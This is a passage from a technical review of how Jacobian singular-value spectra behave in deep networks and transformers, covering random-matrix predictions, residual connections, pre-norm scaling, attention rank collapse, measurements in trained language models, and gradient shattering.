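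The spectrum affects how real networks learn. In 2017, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units to classify small photographs, all starting from χ = 1. With each of four training algorithms, orthogonal tanh networks with small activations learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. These results support the theory's account of training, but the experiments didn't test whether concept readouts were more reliable in the faster networks.

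### Which limit comes first

These results take the width to infinity while the depth stays fixed. The opposite order, with fixed width and growing depth, gives a different picture. It is easiest to describe with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of each singular value, λᵢ = log(sᵢ)/L, which is its average logarithmic growth per layer. As the depth increases, each exponent settles at a fixed number. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, give the value for the i-th largest singular value of a Gaussian product as

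μᵢ = ½ [log(2/N) + ψ((N − i + 1)/2)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The largest and smallest exponents differ, so the condition number grows exponentially with depth, roughly as exp(L(μ₁ − μ_N)). For two-by-two matrices, it doubles with each layer. At a width of 4,096, it grows about 120-fold per layer and would reach roughly 10⁶⁷ after 32 layers.

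A condition number of 10⁶⁷ is a good reason not to invert the Jacobian, but it is a poor guide to the reliability of a forward readout, because it depends entirely on the single weakest direction, which hardly affects the readout. The same network still has an effective rank of about 124.

The failure is worse if one direction dominates all the others, because every word then pulls back to nearly the same vector. In Hanin and Paouris's formula, the ratio of the two largest singular values grows only as exp(L/2N). At a width of 4,096, the network would need about 19,000 layers for the strongest direction to exceed the second tenfold. The earlier example of ten identical layers collapsed much faster because every layer stretched the same direction, which independent random layers don't do.

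Real networks have finite depth and finite width, so the useful question is what happens when both are large. Hanin and Nica followed the squared length of a single vector through the product. In a linear Gaussian network, each layer multiplies it by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. One such factor hardly matters in a wide network, but L of them accumulate. The logarithm of the squared length approaches a Gaussian distribution with variance v and mean −v/2, where

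v = 2L/N for linear Gaussian networks, and v = 5L/N for ReLU networks

The ratio of depth to width determines v. If the width goes to infinity first, v is zero and the length doesn't fluctuate, but if the depth goes to infinity first, v grows without limit.

For the 32-layer Llama and OLMo models with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, this ratio is 1/128 (about 0.008). The ReLU formula then gives v ≈ 0.04, so the length of a pulled-back direction would typically vary by about 10 per cent from one random network to another. Counting attention and the MLP as separate layers raises this to about 14 per cent. These models are not ReLU networks without skip connections, so the figures are only a guide to which limit applies. The variation is small enough that the limit where width goes to infinity first clearly fits better, so the effective ranks in the table are more relevant than the exponential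 condition number.

The ratio of width to depth also affects methods that interpret individual singular vectors. *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems* (Akemann, Burda and Kieburg, 2018) analyses products of complex Gaussian matrices and compares the fluctuation of each Lyapunov exponent with its distance from the next. For the largest exponents, the fluctuation is √(N/L) times the distance, or about 11 times for a width N of 4,096 and L = 32 layers. The top singular values therefore have no clear gaps between them, so by Wedin's theorem a small error in the Jacobian could change the leading singular vectors a lot. The weakest directions are well separated at any large depth, but they are of little use to a readout.

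The overall distribution, unlike these finer details, doesn't depend on which limit comes first. In *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, Hanin and Jiang (2025) proved that the singular values, each raised to the power 2/L, become evenly spread between 0 and 1 as depth and width grow, whatever their relative rates. The median squared singular value is therefore about 2⁻ᴸ, so even at χ = 1 most directions shrink exponentially with depth. The result also holds for non-Gaussian weights, provided they are independent and have mean zero, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded probability density.

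For language models, the most important assumption is that the layers are independent. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the directions one layer stretches may line up with those the next one stretches, in which case neither free probability nor these theorems would apply. A skip connection also changes the starting point by adding the identity to every factor. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) notes that researchers have extended the analysis of order and chaos to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, but again with the aim of choosing good initial weights.

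## How do residual connections change the prediction?

How much a residual connection helps depends on the size of the rest of the layer's Jacobian relative to the identity. In the simplest model, every layer has the Jacobian I + εA, where A comes from the layer's own computation (its branch) and ε is the branch's strength.

### Weak branches keep growth small

A block turns a nudge δ of length 1 into δ + εAδ, whose squared length is

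1 + 2ε(δ · Aδ) + ε²‖Aδ‖²

If A has independent random entries with mean zero, Aδ is as likely to point along δ as against it, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages ε²χ, where χ is the mean squared singular value of A. L independent blocks therefore have a mean squared singular value of

(1 + ε²χ)ᴸ

Every factor is at least 1, so on average gradients can grow but not vanish. With χ = 1 and 32 blocks, the product of the factors is 2³², or about 4 billion, for full-strength branches (ε = 1) and about 2.7 for ε² = 1/32. Setting ε² = 1/L keeps the product below e ≈ 2.718 at any depth L.

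A factor of 4 billion would not by itself change a ranking of words, because the ranking doesn't depend on overall scale. The spread of the singular values matters more. If A is Gaussian with χ = 1, the squared singular values of one block, rescaled to average 1, have variance (2ε² + ε⁴)/(1 + ε²)². These variances add across blocks, as they do without skip connections. At ε = 1 they total 24 over 32 blocks, giving an effective rank of 164 at a width of 4,096. The same Gaussian network without skip connections has an effective rank of 124, so adding a skip connection to full-strength branches hardly helps. With weaker branches, at ε² = 1/32, the effective rank is about 1,400.

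Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, derived the same kind of growth factor for fully connected residual networks. If the residual branch has two weight matrices with variances σ_w² and σ_v², the mean squared gradient grows by a factor of 1 + σ_v²σ_w²E[φ′²] at each layer during backpropagation, where E[φ′²] is the mean squared slope of the activation function. For ReLU, E[φ′²] is always one half, so the gradient grows exponentially with depth. With σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, the factor is about 2.27, and their simulated ReLU networks overflowed numerically after around 100 layers.

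The mean squared gradient grows more slowly with tanh. The norm of the residual stream increases with depth, so later branches receive larger inputs, where tanh is flatter and passes on less of any small change. The mean squared gradient then grows roughly as exp(a√L) for some constant a. With one weight matrix per branch and σ_w = 1, a is about 1.06, which gives a factor of about 400 over 32 layers. This figure is rough because the approximation only becomes very good at around 1,000 layers.

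These results assume infinitely wide layers with random weights and no normalisation or convolution. They also assume that the backward pass uses fresh weights and that gradients are independent of activations. Yang and Schoenholz acknowledge that the second of these assumptions is not strictly true, but their formulas matched simulated networks well.

In their training experiments on handwritten digits, tanh networks did best when gradient growth stayed within bounds, but ReLU networks did best just short of numerical overflow, so large gradients are not necessarily a fault. In the ReLU networks, the squared length of the activation grows with each layer forward by the same factor as the squared length of the gradient grows with each layer backward. The product of the two lengths is therefore about the same at every depth, so gradient × activation scores should keep a similar typical size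 even where the gradients explode.

### One number fixes the spectrum

Yang and Schoenholz calculated only the average. Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, used free probability to find the whole spectrum. It depends on a single parameter c, the sum of ε²χ over all blocks. The activation function matters only through its effect on c. All squared singular values lie between 1/z and z, where

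z = (1 + c + √(c(2 + c))) · exp(√(c(2 + c)))

The condition number is √(z / (1/z)) = z. At c = 1 (ε² = 1/L with χ = 1), it is about 21, and the singular values run from 0.22 to 4.6. At c = 0.125, it is about 2.7. Even a ReLU network comes close to isometry here, although ReLU rules it out in networks with independent random weights and no skip connections.

The derivation assumes independent Gaussian or orthogonal weights at the start of training, with variances that shrink in proportion to 1/L. It also takes both width and depth to infinity, but its result closely matched simulations of fairly small networks, with 10 layers of 500 units. Tarnowski and colleagues also built image classifiers with 10 and 20 blocks and six activation functions, all tuned to c = 0.125, and found the same spectrum in each. Most of them learned at similar speeds, but the sigmoid networks were much slower, so a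 good initial spectrum doesn't guarantee good training.

A residual network can be isometric without weak branches. *Dynamical Isometry for Residual Networks* (Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2022) proposes an initialisation called RISOTTO that makes each ReLU block an exact rotation or reflection at finite width and depth. It uses the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which lets suitably paired weights recover the negative values that ReLU discards. Earlier schemes such as Fixup and SkipInit obtain isometry by switching the branches off at the start, which leaves the blocks with little variety to learn from. RISOTTO keeps the branches on, and networks initialised with it trained better in most of the experiments. Its weights are random but coordinated, and the formulas above do not account for this coordination. The isometry is guaranteed only until training begins.

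### Pre-normalised transformers

Most large language models are pre-norm, meaning they normalise the stream before it enters each branch. If σ is the stream's standard deviation, the branch receives roughly h/σ, so doubling σ halves the effect of a given change in h on the branch's input. The branch's Jacobian therefore scales as 1/σ. In effect, the stream's growth determines ε, so no one has to choose it.

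Suppose each block adds an independent random vector with variance 1. The squared lengths of independent vectors add up, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes, so the stream has variance k after k blocks. The next block then has ε² = 1/k and, with χ = 1, multiplies the mean squared length of a nudge by 1 + 1/k, which equals (k + 1)/k. From layer ℓ to layer L, the product is

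(ℓ + 1)/ℓ × (ℓ + 2)/(ℓ + 1) × ⋯ × L/(L − 1) = L/ℓ

In a model with 40 layers, the mean squared gain to the output is 10 from layer 4, 2 from layer 20 and 1.1 from layer 36. Counting attention and the MLP as separate blocks doubles both L and ℓ, so the ratio L/ℓ doesn't change.

Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) support this picture for networks made of MLP layers in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*. They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, normalising before each branch and using full-strength skip connections removes exponential growth and decay at any weight variance. Their formulas imply a gain of about L/ℓ raised to a power equal to the branch's mean squared slope divided by the variance it adds to the stream. For ReLU without biases this power is 1, as in the simple model. Biases lower it because they lengthen the stream without passing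 on any of the nudge.

Measurements match the predicted direction of the effect. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared gradient sizes in small language models at the start of training. In the pre-norm model, gradients were larger in the early layers than in the later ones. A post-norm model, which normalises after adding each update, showed the opposite pattern, with severely vanishing gradients in the early layers. The L/ℓ formula does not apply to post-norm models.

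The formula also leaves out several things that could change the numbers:

- The initial token vectors have a variance of their own. If it equals that of 10 updates, the gain from layer 4 falls from 10 to 50/14, or about 3.6.
- Updates need not be independent of the stream. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports a correlation between the two. If every update pointed along the stream, its variance would grow with the square of depth, though in practice the growth was not that large.
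- Later layers can learn to produce larger updates. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* observed this in trained models and attributes it to the learned scale factors in normalisation. Late blocks would then stretch nudges more than 1/k suggests.
- Training may line up the directions that successive blocks stretch, as in networks without skip connections.
- The model follows one position at a time, so it ignores what attention does between positions.

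### The curse of depth

If each update is small compared with the stream, late blocks change it little. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, describe this as a waste of computation. They removed single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Many layers beyond the 18th could be removed individually with little loss in performance. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing deep layers did much more harm than removing early ones.

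Sun and colleagues also plotted the Jacobians of individual blocks in LLaMA2-7B and found that they get closer to the identity with depth. However, they averaged the Jacobians over tokens, which can cancel entries whose signs differ between tokens. The Jacobian at a single token may therefore be further from the identity than the plotted average.

The proposed cause is that the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth, but the supporting analysis gives exponential growth only as an upper limit, with linear growth as the lower one. Exponential growth is also hard to reconcile with the analysis's assumption that the branches' constants stay fixed. If normalisation keeps each branch's output at a fixed size, the stream's length can grow at most linearly and its variance at most quadratically. The main conclusion holds without exponential growth, since in the L/ℓ model the 36th block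 has a squared strength of only 1/35.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. Block Jacobians got closer to the identity with depth. They also replaced each layer with its best-fitting linear map. The share of layers for which this raised the model's loss by more than 10 per cent fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer one.

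Near-identity blocks are a problem for training, but they help gradient readouts because they transmit directions almost unchanged. This would explain why even the logit lens, which sets J = I, works tolerably near the end of a network. If a linear map can replace a layer, that layer's Jacobian should be nearly the same for every input. Derivatives should then predict the effects of large changes better there, and averaging the Jacobian over texts should lose less information.

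Making transport between layers more even does not necessarily make the late layers more useful. One proposed remedy, from Sun and colleagues, multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. They report lower loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simple model above, this scaling would reduce the gain between layers 4 and 40 from 10 to about 2, but it would also shrink the late updates further, from about 1/36 of the stream's variance at layer 36 to about 1/150. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) likewise found that, in trained models, the method concentrated computation in earlier layers instead of making better use of later ones. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models using the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

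### What attention adds

Everything so far concerns directions within the stream at one position. Attention also mixes positions by replacing each position's vector with a weighted average of the vectors at many positions. Repeated averaging makes the vectors alike, and when they become identical, the matrix with one row per token has rank 1. Researchers call this rank collapse.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that tokens become alike extremely fast in networks made only of attention. As tokens become more similar, they receive more equal attention, so the next layer's averaging makes them more similar still. In their bound, each layer roughly cubes the difference between tokens. If the difference starts at 0.5 and the constants equal 1, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three. MLPs slow this collapse,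 and skip connections can prevent it because they create a route through the network that bypasses every attention layer. Normalisation does not help in their analysis.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that skip connections don't keep tokens distinct in very deep networks unless the branches are weak. They assumed that every position attends equally to all others and that the MLPs are linear. Under these assumptions, each attention layer multiplies the squared length of the part the tokens share by 1 + ε² on average, and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged.

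For 100 tokens that start out orthogonal, their formulas give an average correlation of (G − 1)/(G + 99), where G = (1 + ε²)ᴸ. At full strength (ε = 1), the correlation is 0.24 after 5 layers, 0.91 after 10 and indistinguishable from 1 after 32. With ε² = 1/32, it is about 0.02 after 32 layers. Weak branches therefore preserve the differences between tokens as well as the directions within the stream. In their experiments without this scaling, pre-norm appeared to slow the collapse.

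Noci and colleagues proved that under rank collapse, the gradients for the query and key weights, which determine the attention pattern, vanish. If all tokens carry the same vector, changing how attention weights them has no effect. The same argument applies to derivatives with respect to activations, so a gradient readout would miss any influence that works by redirecting attention. The resulting uniform attention also makes the gradient of an output equal at every position other than the output's own, so a saliency map could not show which earlier token mattered.

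*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) later replaced the assumption of uniform attention with a random attention matrix, whose entries are the weights between positions, and studied its singular values. The largest stays near 1, while the others shrink as one over the square root of the number of tokens. At 2,500 tokens, they are about a fiftieth as large, up to a constant factor. Even a single attention layer therefore transmits little except an average when the context is long. Subtracting the uniform part of the matrix removes the gap between the largest singular value and the rest, and in their experiments this reduced rank collapse and slowed gradient growth.

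Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, found a threshold in the initial size of the query and key weights. Below it, attention is nearly uniform and tokens collapse unless the skip connection is strong enough for the network's depth. Above it, attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens, which makes training unstable. Their theory is exact for infinitely long sequences and infinitely wide layers, and it correctly predicted which initial weights would fail in a 60-layer BERT model. A transformer that trained successfully is therefore unlikely to have started in full collapse, although training can change its attention patterns completely.

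### The predicted layer profile

For a single position, the L/ℓ model also predicts how uneven the transport is. Adding up 1/k over the remaining blocks gives c, and the formula of Tarnowski and colleagues then gives the condition number. The effective rank follows from the variances of the individual blocks. For a 40-layer pre-norm network with Gaussian branches, the results are:

| Starting layer | Mean squared gain to the output | Condition number | Effective rank as a share of width |
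|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | about 180 | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | about 42 | 28% |
| 20 | 2 | about 12 | 43% |
| 36 | 1.1 | about 2.5 | 83% |

The figures for layer 4 are the least certain, because the spectrum formula assumes weak branches and those in the first few blocks are fairly strong. It is still clear that transport to the output is nearly isometric in late layers and becomes steadily more uneven towards the input, without the abrupt failure that exponential growth would produce.

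In this model, a lens should still be able to tell most words apart even in the early layers. At a width of 4,096, two random output directions pulled back to layer 4 would have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.016 at the output. If readouts from a trained model's early layers are mostly noise, the spread that random layers produce is probably not the only cause.

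The profile describes only how faithfully the later layers carry a direction to the output, not whether a layer holds a given concept. Layer 36 could have its directions carried very faithfully and still lack the concept a researcher is looking for, while layer 4 could hold that concept even though later layers carry its directions much less evenly.

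## Do trained networks have the spectra that the theory predicts?

Random-weight theory predicts the average size of a layer's Jacobian fairly well in trained language models, but it badly underestimates how unevenly the layers stretch different directions.

### The average stretch

*Chaos in reason* tested a formula for χ, the mean squared singular value, on the MLPs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Each MLP has three weight matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices expand the vector, and the "down" matrix returns it to its original length. The formula is

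χ ≈ F_down (F_gate · d² + F_up · s²)

Each F measures the size of one weight matrix, s² is the mean square of the gate's output, and d² is the mean square of each hidden unit's sensitivity to its gate. Like the random-weight theory, the formula ignores correlations between the rows of the weight matrices, but it still tracked the exact χ throughout the trained network. The main errors were in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the measured average.

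The same paper followed a small nudge to one token through the layers. The nudge grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. The L/ℓ model predicts the first two stages, because a nudge that starts early grows mostly in the early layers. It does not predict the shrinkage, because a random branch lengthens a nudge on average. The trained late layers must therefore partly cancel the nudge.

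### The spread

The spread of the singular values changes far more during training. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* compared OLMo 3 7B before and after training, using an effective rank based on the entropy of the squared singular values. This measure is never smaller than the effective rank defined earlier, so it makes the singular values look at least as even.

| Model | Last layer alone | All layers |
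|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 4,006 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | – | about 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 436 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, trained | – | 5.9 |

The untrained figures roughly match the theory's predictions. For the last of 32 layers, the L/ℓ model gives an effective rank of about 94 per cent of the width. Untrained OLMo has 98 per cent, but trained Llama has 11 per cent.

This collapse is severe for a readout at Llama's first layer. Two random output directions pulled back to that layer would have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.4 or more, compared with 0.016 at the output. The effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, so a readout from the middle of the network is less affected.

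Late branches become weaker relative to the identity, but by much less than the theory predicts. In Llama, the ratio of the branch Jacobian's size to the whole block Jacobian's size falls with depth from 0.96 to 0.52. If the branch is uncorrelated with the identity, a ratio of 0.52 corresponds to a squared branch strength of about 0.37, whereas the L/ℓ model gives about 0.03 near layer 30.

A likely reason is that trained layers write larger updates as the stream grows. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied more than 30 language models and found that the stream's length grows roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models. In untrained models, the updates are about equal in size. Training also straightens a token's path through the layers. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly straight line, trained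 models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. Successive updates therefore point in more similar directions than the independent random updates in the theoretical model.

Condition numbers differ even more from what the theory predicts. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* found that the condition number of a single Llama layer is about 10⁶ in layers 0 to 4, between 10² and 10³ in layers 5 to 19, and between 10⁵ and 10⁶ in layers 20 to 31. If the blocks near the output were random and as weak as the L/ℓ model predicts, their condition numbers would be below 2. The trained late layers must therefore shrink some direction almost to zero, stretch one enormously, or both.

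### How stretching changes during training

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured finite-time Lyapunov exponents in two small models, at eleven public training checkpoints of Pythia-70M and six of Pythia-160M. Farid treated each layer as a map on the whole residual stream of a 16-token text and estimated the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector. The results are averages over eight prompts.

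| Measure, untrained → trained | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean single-layer exponent | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent, per layer | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence, κ | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

The single-layer exponent is the logarithm of the largest singular value minus the logarithm of the stream's growth. An exponent of 2.32 means that the perturbation the layer stretches most grows about ten times as much as the stream does. Before training, this exponent fell with depth in both models, from 1.19 to 0.39 in Pythia-160M, which agrees with the prediction that later branches start out weaker.

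Farid's κ is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest singular value divided by the sum of the corresponding logarithms for the individual layers. It is not a condition number. A value of 1 means that each layer maps its most-stretched direction exactly onto the next layer's most-stretched direction. In trained Pythia-160M, the whole stack stretches its most-stretched direction about 1,000-fold, whereas perfect alignment would stretch it more than 10¹³-fold.

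The whole-stack exponent of Pythia-70M settled within the first 3 per cent of training, while the single-layer exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint. Farid concludes that the layers become individually more sensitive while their expanding directions become less aligned. However, κ would also fall if each layer concentrated its stretching in fewer directions, because a nudge leaving one layer would then be less likely to line up with a direction that the next layer stretches strongly. The measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they come from very small models and short texts.

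### Do successive layers line up?

Aubry and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They removed the skip connection from each block's Jacobian and compared the leading singular vectors of different blocks. These vectors lined up across depth only in trained models. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, the alignment grew throughout training and became especially strong between neighbouring layers. This extends the work of Li and Papyan (2023), who found the same kind of alignment in ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks with skip connections, and called it Residual Alignment.

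Across models, average coupling also correlated strongly with benchmark scores (R² = 0.8). But the coupling score depends partly on the shape of the spectrum, so two Jacobians with ten equal leading singular values would score about 0.68 out of 1 even if their directions were unrelated. The plots of the underlying matrices are better evidence for alignment, because a clear diagonal appears in them only after training.

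Architecture cannot explain the disagreement with Farid, because both groups studied Pythia models. Size is also unlikely to explain it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* compared each layer's 64 leading output directions with the next layer's 64 leading input directions. In all its models, including ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the overlap was at or near 0.016, the value for random directions.

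The choice of measure explains more of why strong coupling is compatible with moderate growth. Aubry and colleagues compare input directions across layers, and likewise output directions, but growth through the stack depends on whether one layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions. Suppose every branch reads a unit direction v and writes to a perpendicular unit direction u, so that each layer's Jacobian is I + uvᵀ. The branches are perfectly coupled by their measure, but what one layer writes never reaches the direction that the next one reads. The product of 32 such layers is I + 32uvᵀ, which stretches its strongest direction about 32-fold. If u and v were the same direction, the product would stretch it by 2³², or about 4 billion.

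This doesn't resolve the conflict in late layers. Near the end of Llama, a layer's leading input and output directions overlap by up to 0.70, where 1 is complete overlap. If neighbouring layers also shared their input directions, each layer's outputs should overlap with the next layer's inputs, but they don't. Removing the skip connection may matter, because it changes which directions count as leading. The inputs also differed, since Aubry and colleagues used whole prompts and the other study used isolated tokens. Computing both measures on the same Jacobians could settle the question.

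### Jacobians across half a network

Products of single-token Jacobians leave out the surrounding text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* avoided this by differentiating through the second half of four models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. It used 96 texts, including prose in six languages, computer code, mathematics, poems and recipes. For each model, it fitted the average spectrum of the Jacobians to a power law, in which the i-th largest singular value is proportional to i^(−α). In such a spectrum, a few singular values are well above the rest, which decline gradually.

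The spectrum of a random residual network would have a different shape. In the L/ℓ model, all singular values of the Jacobian from the middle of the network to the end lie between about 0.29 and 3.5, and the hundred largest cluster just below the upper limit. How much this difference matters depends on α. If the power law held for all 4,096 singular values, the effective rank would be about 1,800 at α = 0.25, 48 at α = 0.5 and 2.5 at α = 1.

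However, these Jacobians link an activation at one position to the final activation at the next position, so they do not directly test the L/ℓ profile. The skip connection carries information only within a position, so every route between positions must pass through attention at least once. The Jacobians therefore lack the identity term that keeps a residual network well conditioned. They are more relevant to lenses that average over later positions.

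### The detached Jacobian

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) constructs a separate matrix for each input that reproduces the model's output when multiplied by that input. An ordinary Jacobian generally does not do this. The method treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale factors and the nonlinear factors in the MLP as constants during differentiation, which leaves a linear path from input to output without changing the model's output.

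The Swish activation function, x · sigmoid(x), shows how the detached Jacobian differs from the true one. At x = 2, the sigmoid is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the sigmoid constant, as the detached Jacobian does, gives a slope of 0.88, which reproduces the output exactly when multiplied by 2. The true slope is 1.09 because the sigmoid also rises with x, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18. The detached Jacobian therefore reproduces the output at a given input, but it can mispredict how the output changes when that input changes even slightly.

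Golden tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. The reconstruction error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one part in a thousand at 16-bit precision. The matrices had very low stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer generally declined with depth. The stable rank is never larger than the entropy-based effective rank defined earlier, so it makes the collapse look more severe.

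Golden also translated the leading singular vectors into vocabulary words for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the vectors began to turn towards those of the final layer at layer 11, and the word "only" appeared at layer 19. These layer numbers come from a single prompt, so they are only a rough guide. Across the models, early layers gave unintelligible words, and sensible ones appeared fairly abruptly in later layers. The early words may be unintelligible because early layers represent things in directions that do not correspond to output words. A long product of Jacobians cannot be the cause, because the map from the input to an early layer crosses only a few layers.

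### Normalisation and massive activations

Normalisation can keep Lyapunov exponents close to zero. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied models that apply the same attention layer repeatedly and normalise every token's vector after each update. They proved that the largest singular value of one step is at most

(g / R) · (1 + η‖J_att‖)

where g is the largest learned gain in the normalisation, R is the length of the shortest token vector before normalisation, η is the step size and ‖J_att‖ is the largest singular value of the attention layer's Jacobian. A large update tends to lengthen the vectors, which raises R and offsets the growth.

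On Sudoku puzzles, the exponents of normalised models clustered around zero, and only those models reached high accuracy. The most successful had a largest exponent of about 0.1, which amounts to fivefold growth over 16 steps. Exponents were similar in image classification and language modelling.

Standard language models differ in that they contain MLPs and most are pre-norm, so they don't normalize the skip path. These differences may be why the whole-stack exponent in trained Pythia-160M was 0.58, well above zero, although part of that figure reflects growth of the residual stream.

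Normalisation also interacts with massive activations, which are residual-stream entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In a vector of 4,096 entries where one equals 1,000 and the others equal 1, normalisation divides the vector by about 15.7. The branch therefore responds about 16 times less to a small change in the ordinary entries than it would if every entry were 1. This brings the block's Jacobian closer to the identity and improves its conditioning.

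The learned gain can amplify relative errors. Suppose it multiplies the massive entry by 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged. The point-dependent condition number that Budzinskiy and colleagues use is then about 15 for the normalisation step, compared with 1 for a uniform gain. The ordinary entries now make up most of the output, so an error that is tiny relative to the whole input vector can be substantial relative to them.

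Budzinskiy and colleagues compared LayerNorm and RMSNorm on vectors with a massive entry and found that neither is always less sensitive. Their upper bound on attention's sensitivity is smaller when a massive entry is present. Massive activations can therefore worsen the conditioning of a single step, but it is unclear whether they worsen that of the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* skipped the first 16 tokens of each text when fitting its lenses, because extreme activations tend to occur there.

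### Where the random-weight theory breaks down

Training could make the theory's predictions fail by making the layers depend on one another or by making each layer unlike a random matrix. The second explanation accounts for most of the collapse in effective rank. Llama's last layer has an effective rank of 436, which implies that its rescaled squared singular values have a variance of at least 8.4. If all 32 layers had at least this variance and were independent, their variances would add, and the stack's effective rank would be at most about 15. The measured value is 6.7, so the layers may also depend on one another to some extent.

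*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* investigated the source of this unevenness by splitting each layer's Jacobian into a part determined by its eigenvalues and a remainder. In the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), for example, the remainder is the 1 in the upper-right corner. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the stack's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. The same changes had almost no effect in untrained OLMo. Training therefore creates much of the unevenness by adding interactions in which a layer reads from one direction and writes to another.

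The theory's predictions about averages and the general trend with depth hold after training. χ follows from the sizes of the weights and activations, later branches are weaker relative to the identity, and the last layers transmit many more directions than the whole stack does. However, trained layers concentrate their stretching in far fewer directions than random layers do, so the predicted effective ranks and the near-perfect conditioning of late layers do not hold.

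## How quickly do the gradients of nearby inputs diverge as depth grows?

In a deep network, gradients can point in unrelated directions at similar inputs even when they have the right size at every input. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) named this gradient shattering in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* and calculated how quickly it develops with depth in random ReLU networks.

### From a random walk to white noise

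The simplest experiment used networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. It computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. As the input increases, units switch on or off one at a time, and each switch changes the derivative by a small random amount. With 24 layers, the derivative resembled white noise, and its value at one input gave almost no information about its value at the next.

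The gradients diverge because different inputs switch on different units. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths through units that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are random with mean zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only through the paths that are on for both.

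Suppose each layer has N units and the weights have variance 2/N, so that χ = 1 and the gradient stays the same size across layers. About N/2 units per layer are on for each input. If the on-off patterns of two inputs are independent, only about N/4 units are on for both. Each layer then multiplies the covariance between the two gradients by N/4 × 2/N = 1/2, and their correlation after L layers is 1/2ᴸ.

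A skip connection adds the identity to each layer's Jacobian, and the identity is the same for both inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the gradients' squared size by 1 + 1 and their covariance by 1 + 1/2. Their correlation falls to three quarters of its previous value at each layer.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard size across a batch of examples, slows the decay much more. The k-th branch then has a squared strength of only 1/k, as in the L/ℓ model of a pre-norm transformer. It therefore multiplies the squared size by 1 + 1/k and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2k). The correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, or as 1/(β√L) if the designer multiplies every branch by a constant β.

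| Random ReLU network | Correlation after L layers | At 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 0.00000006 |
| Residual | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.001 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | about 1/√L | 0.23 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) for large L | 0.90 |
| Residual, squared branch strength about 1/L | (1 − 1/(2L))ᴸ | 0.60 |

The batch normalisation figures come from multiplying out the layers, because the approximation is poor at this depth. For β = 0.1, it would give a correlation of about 2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

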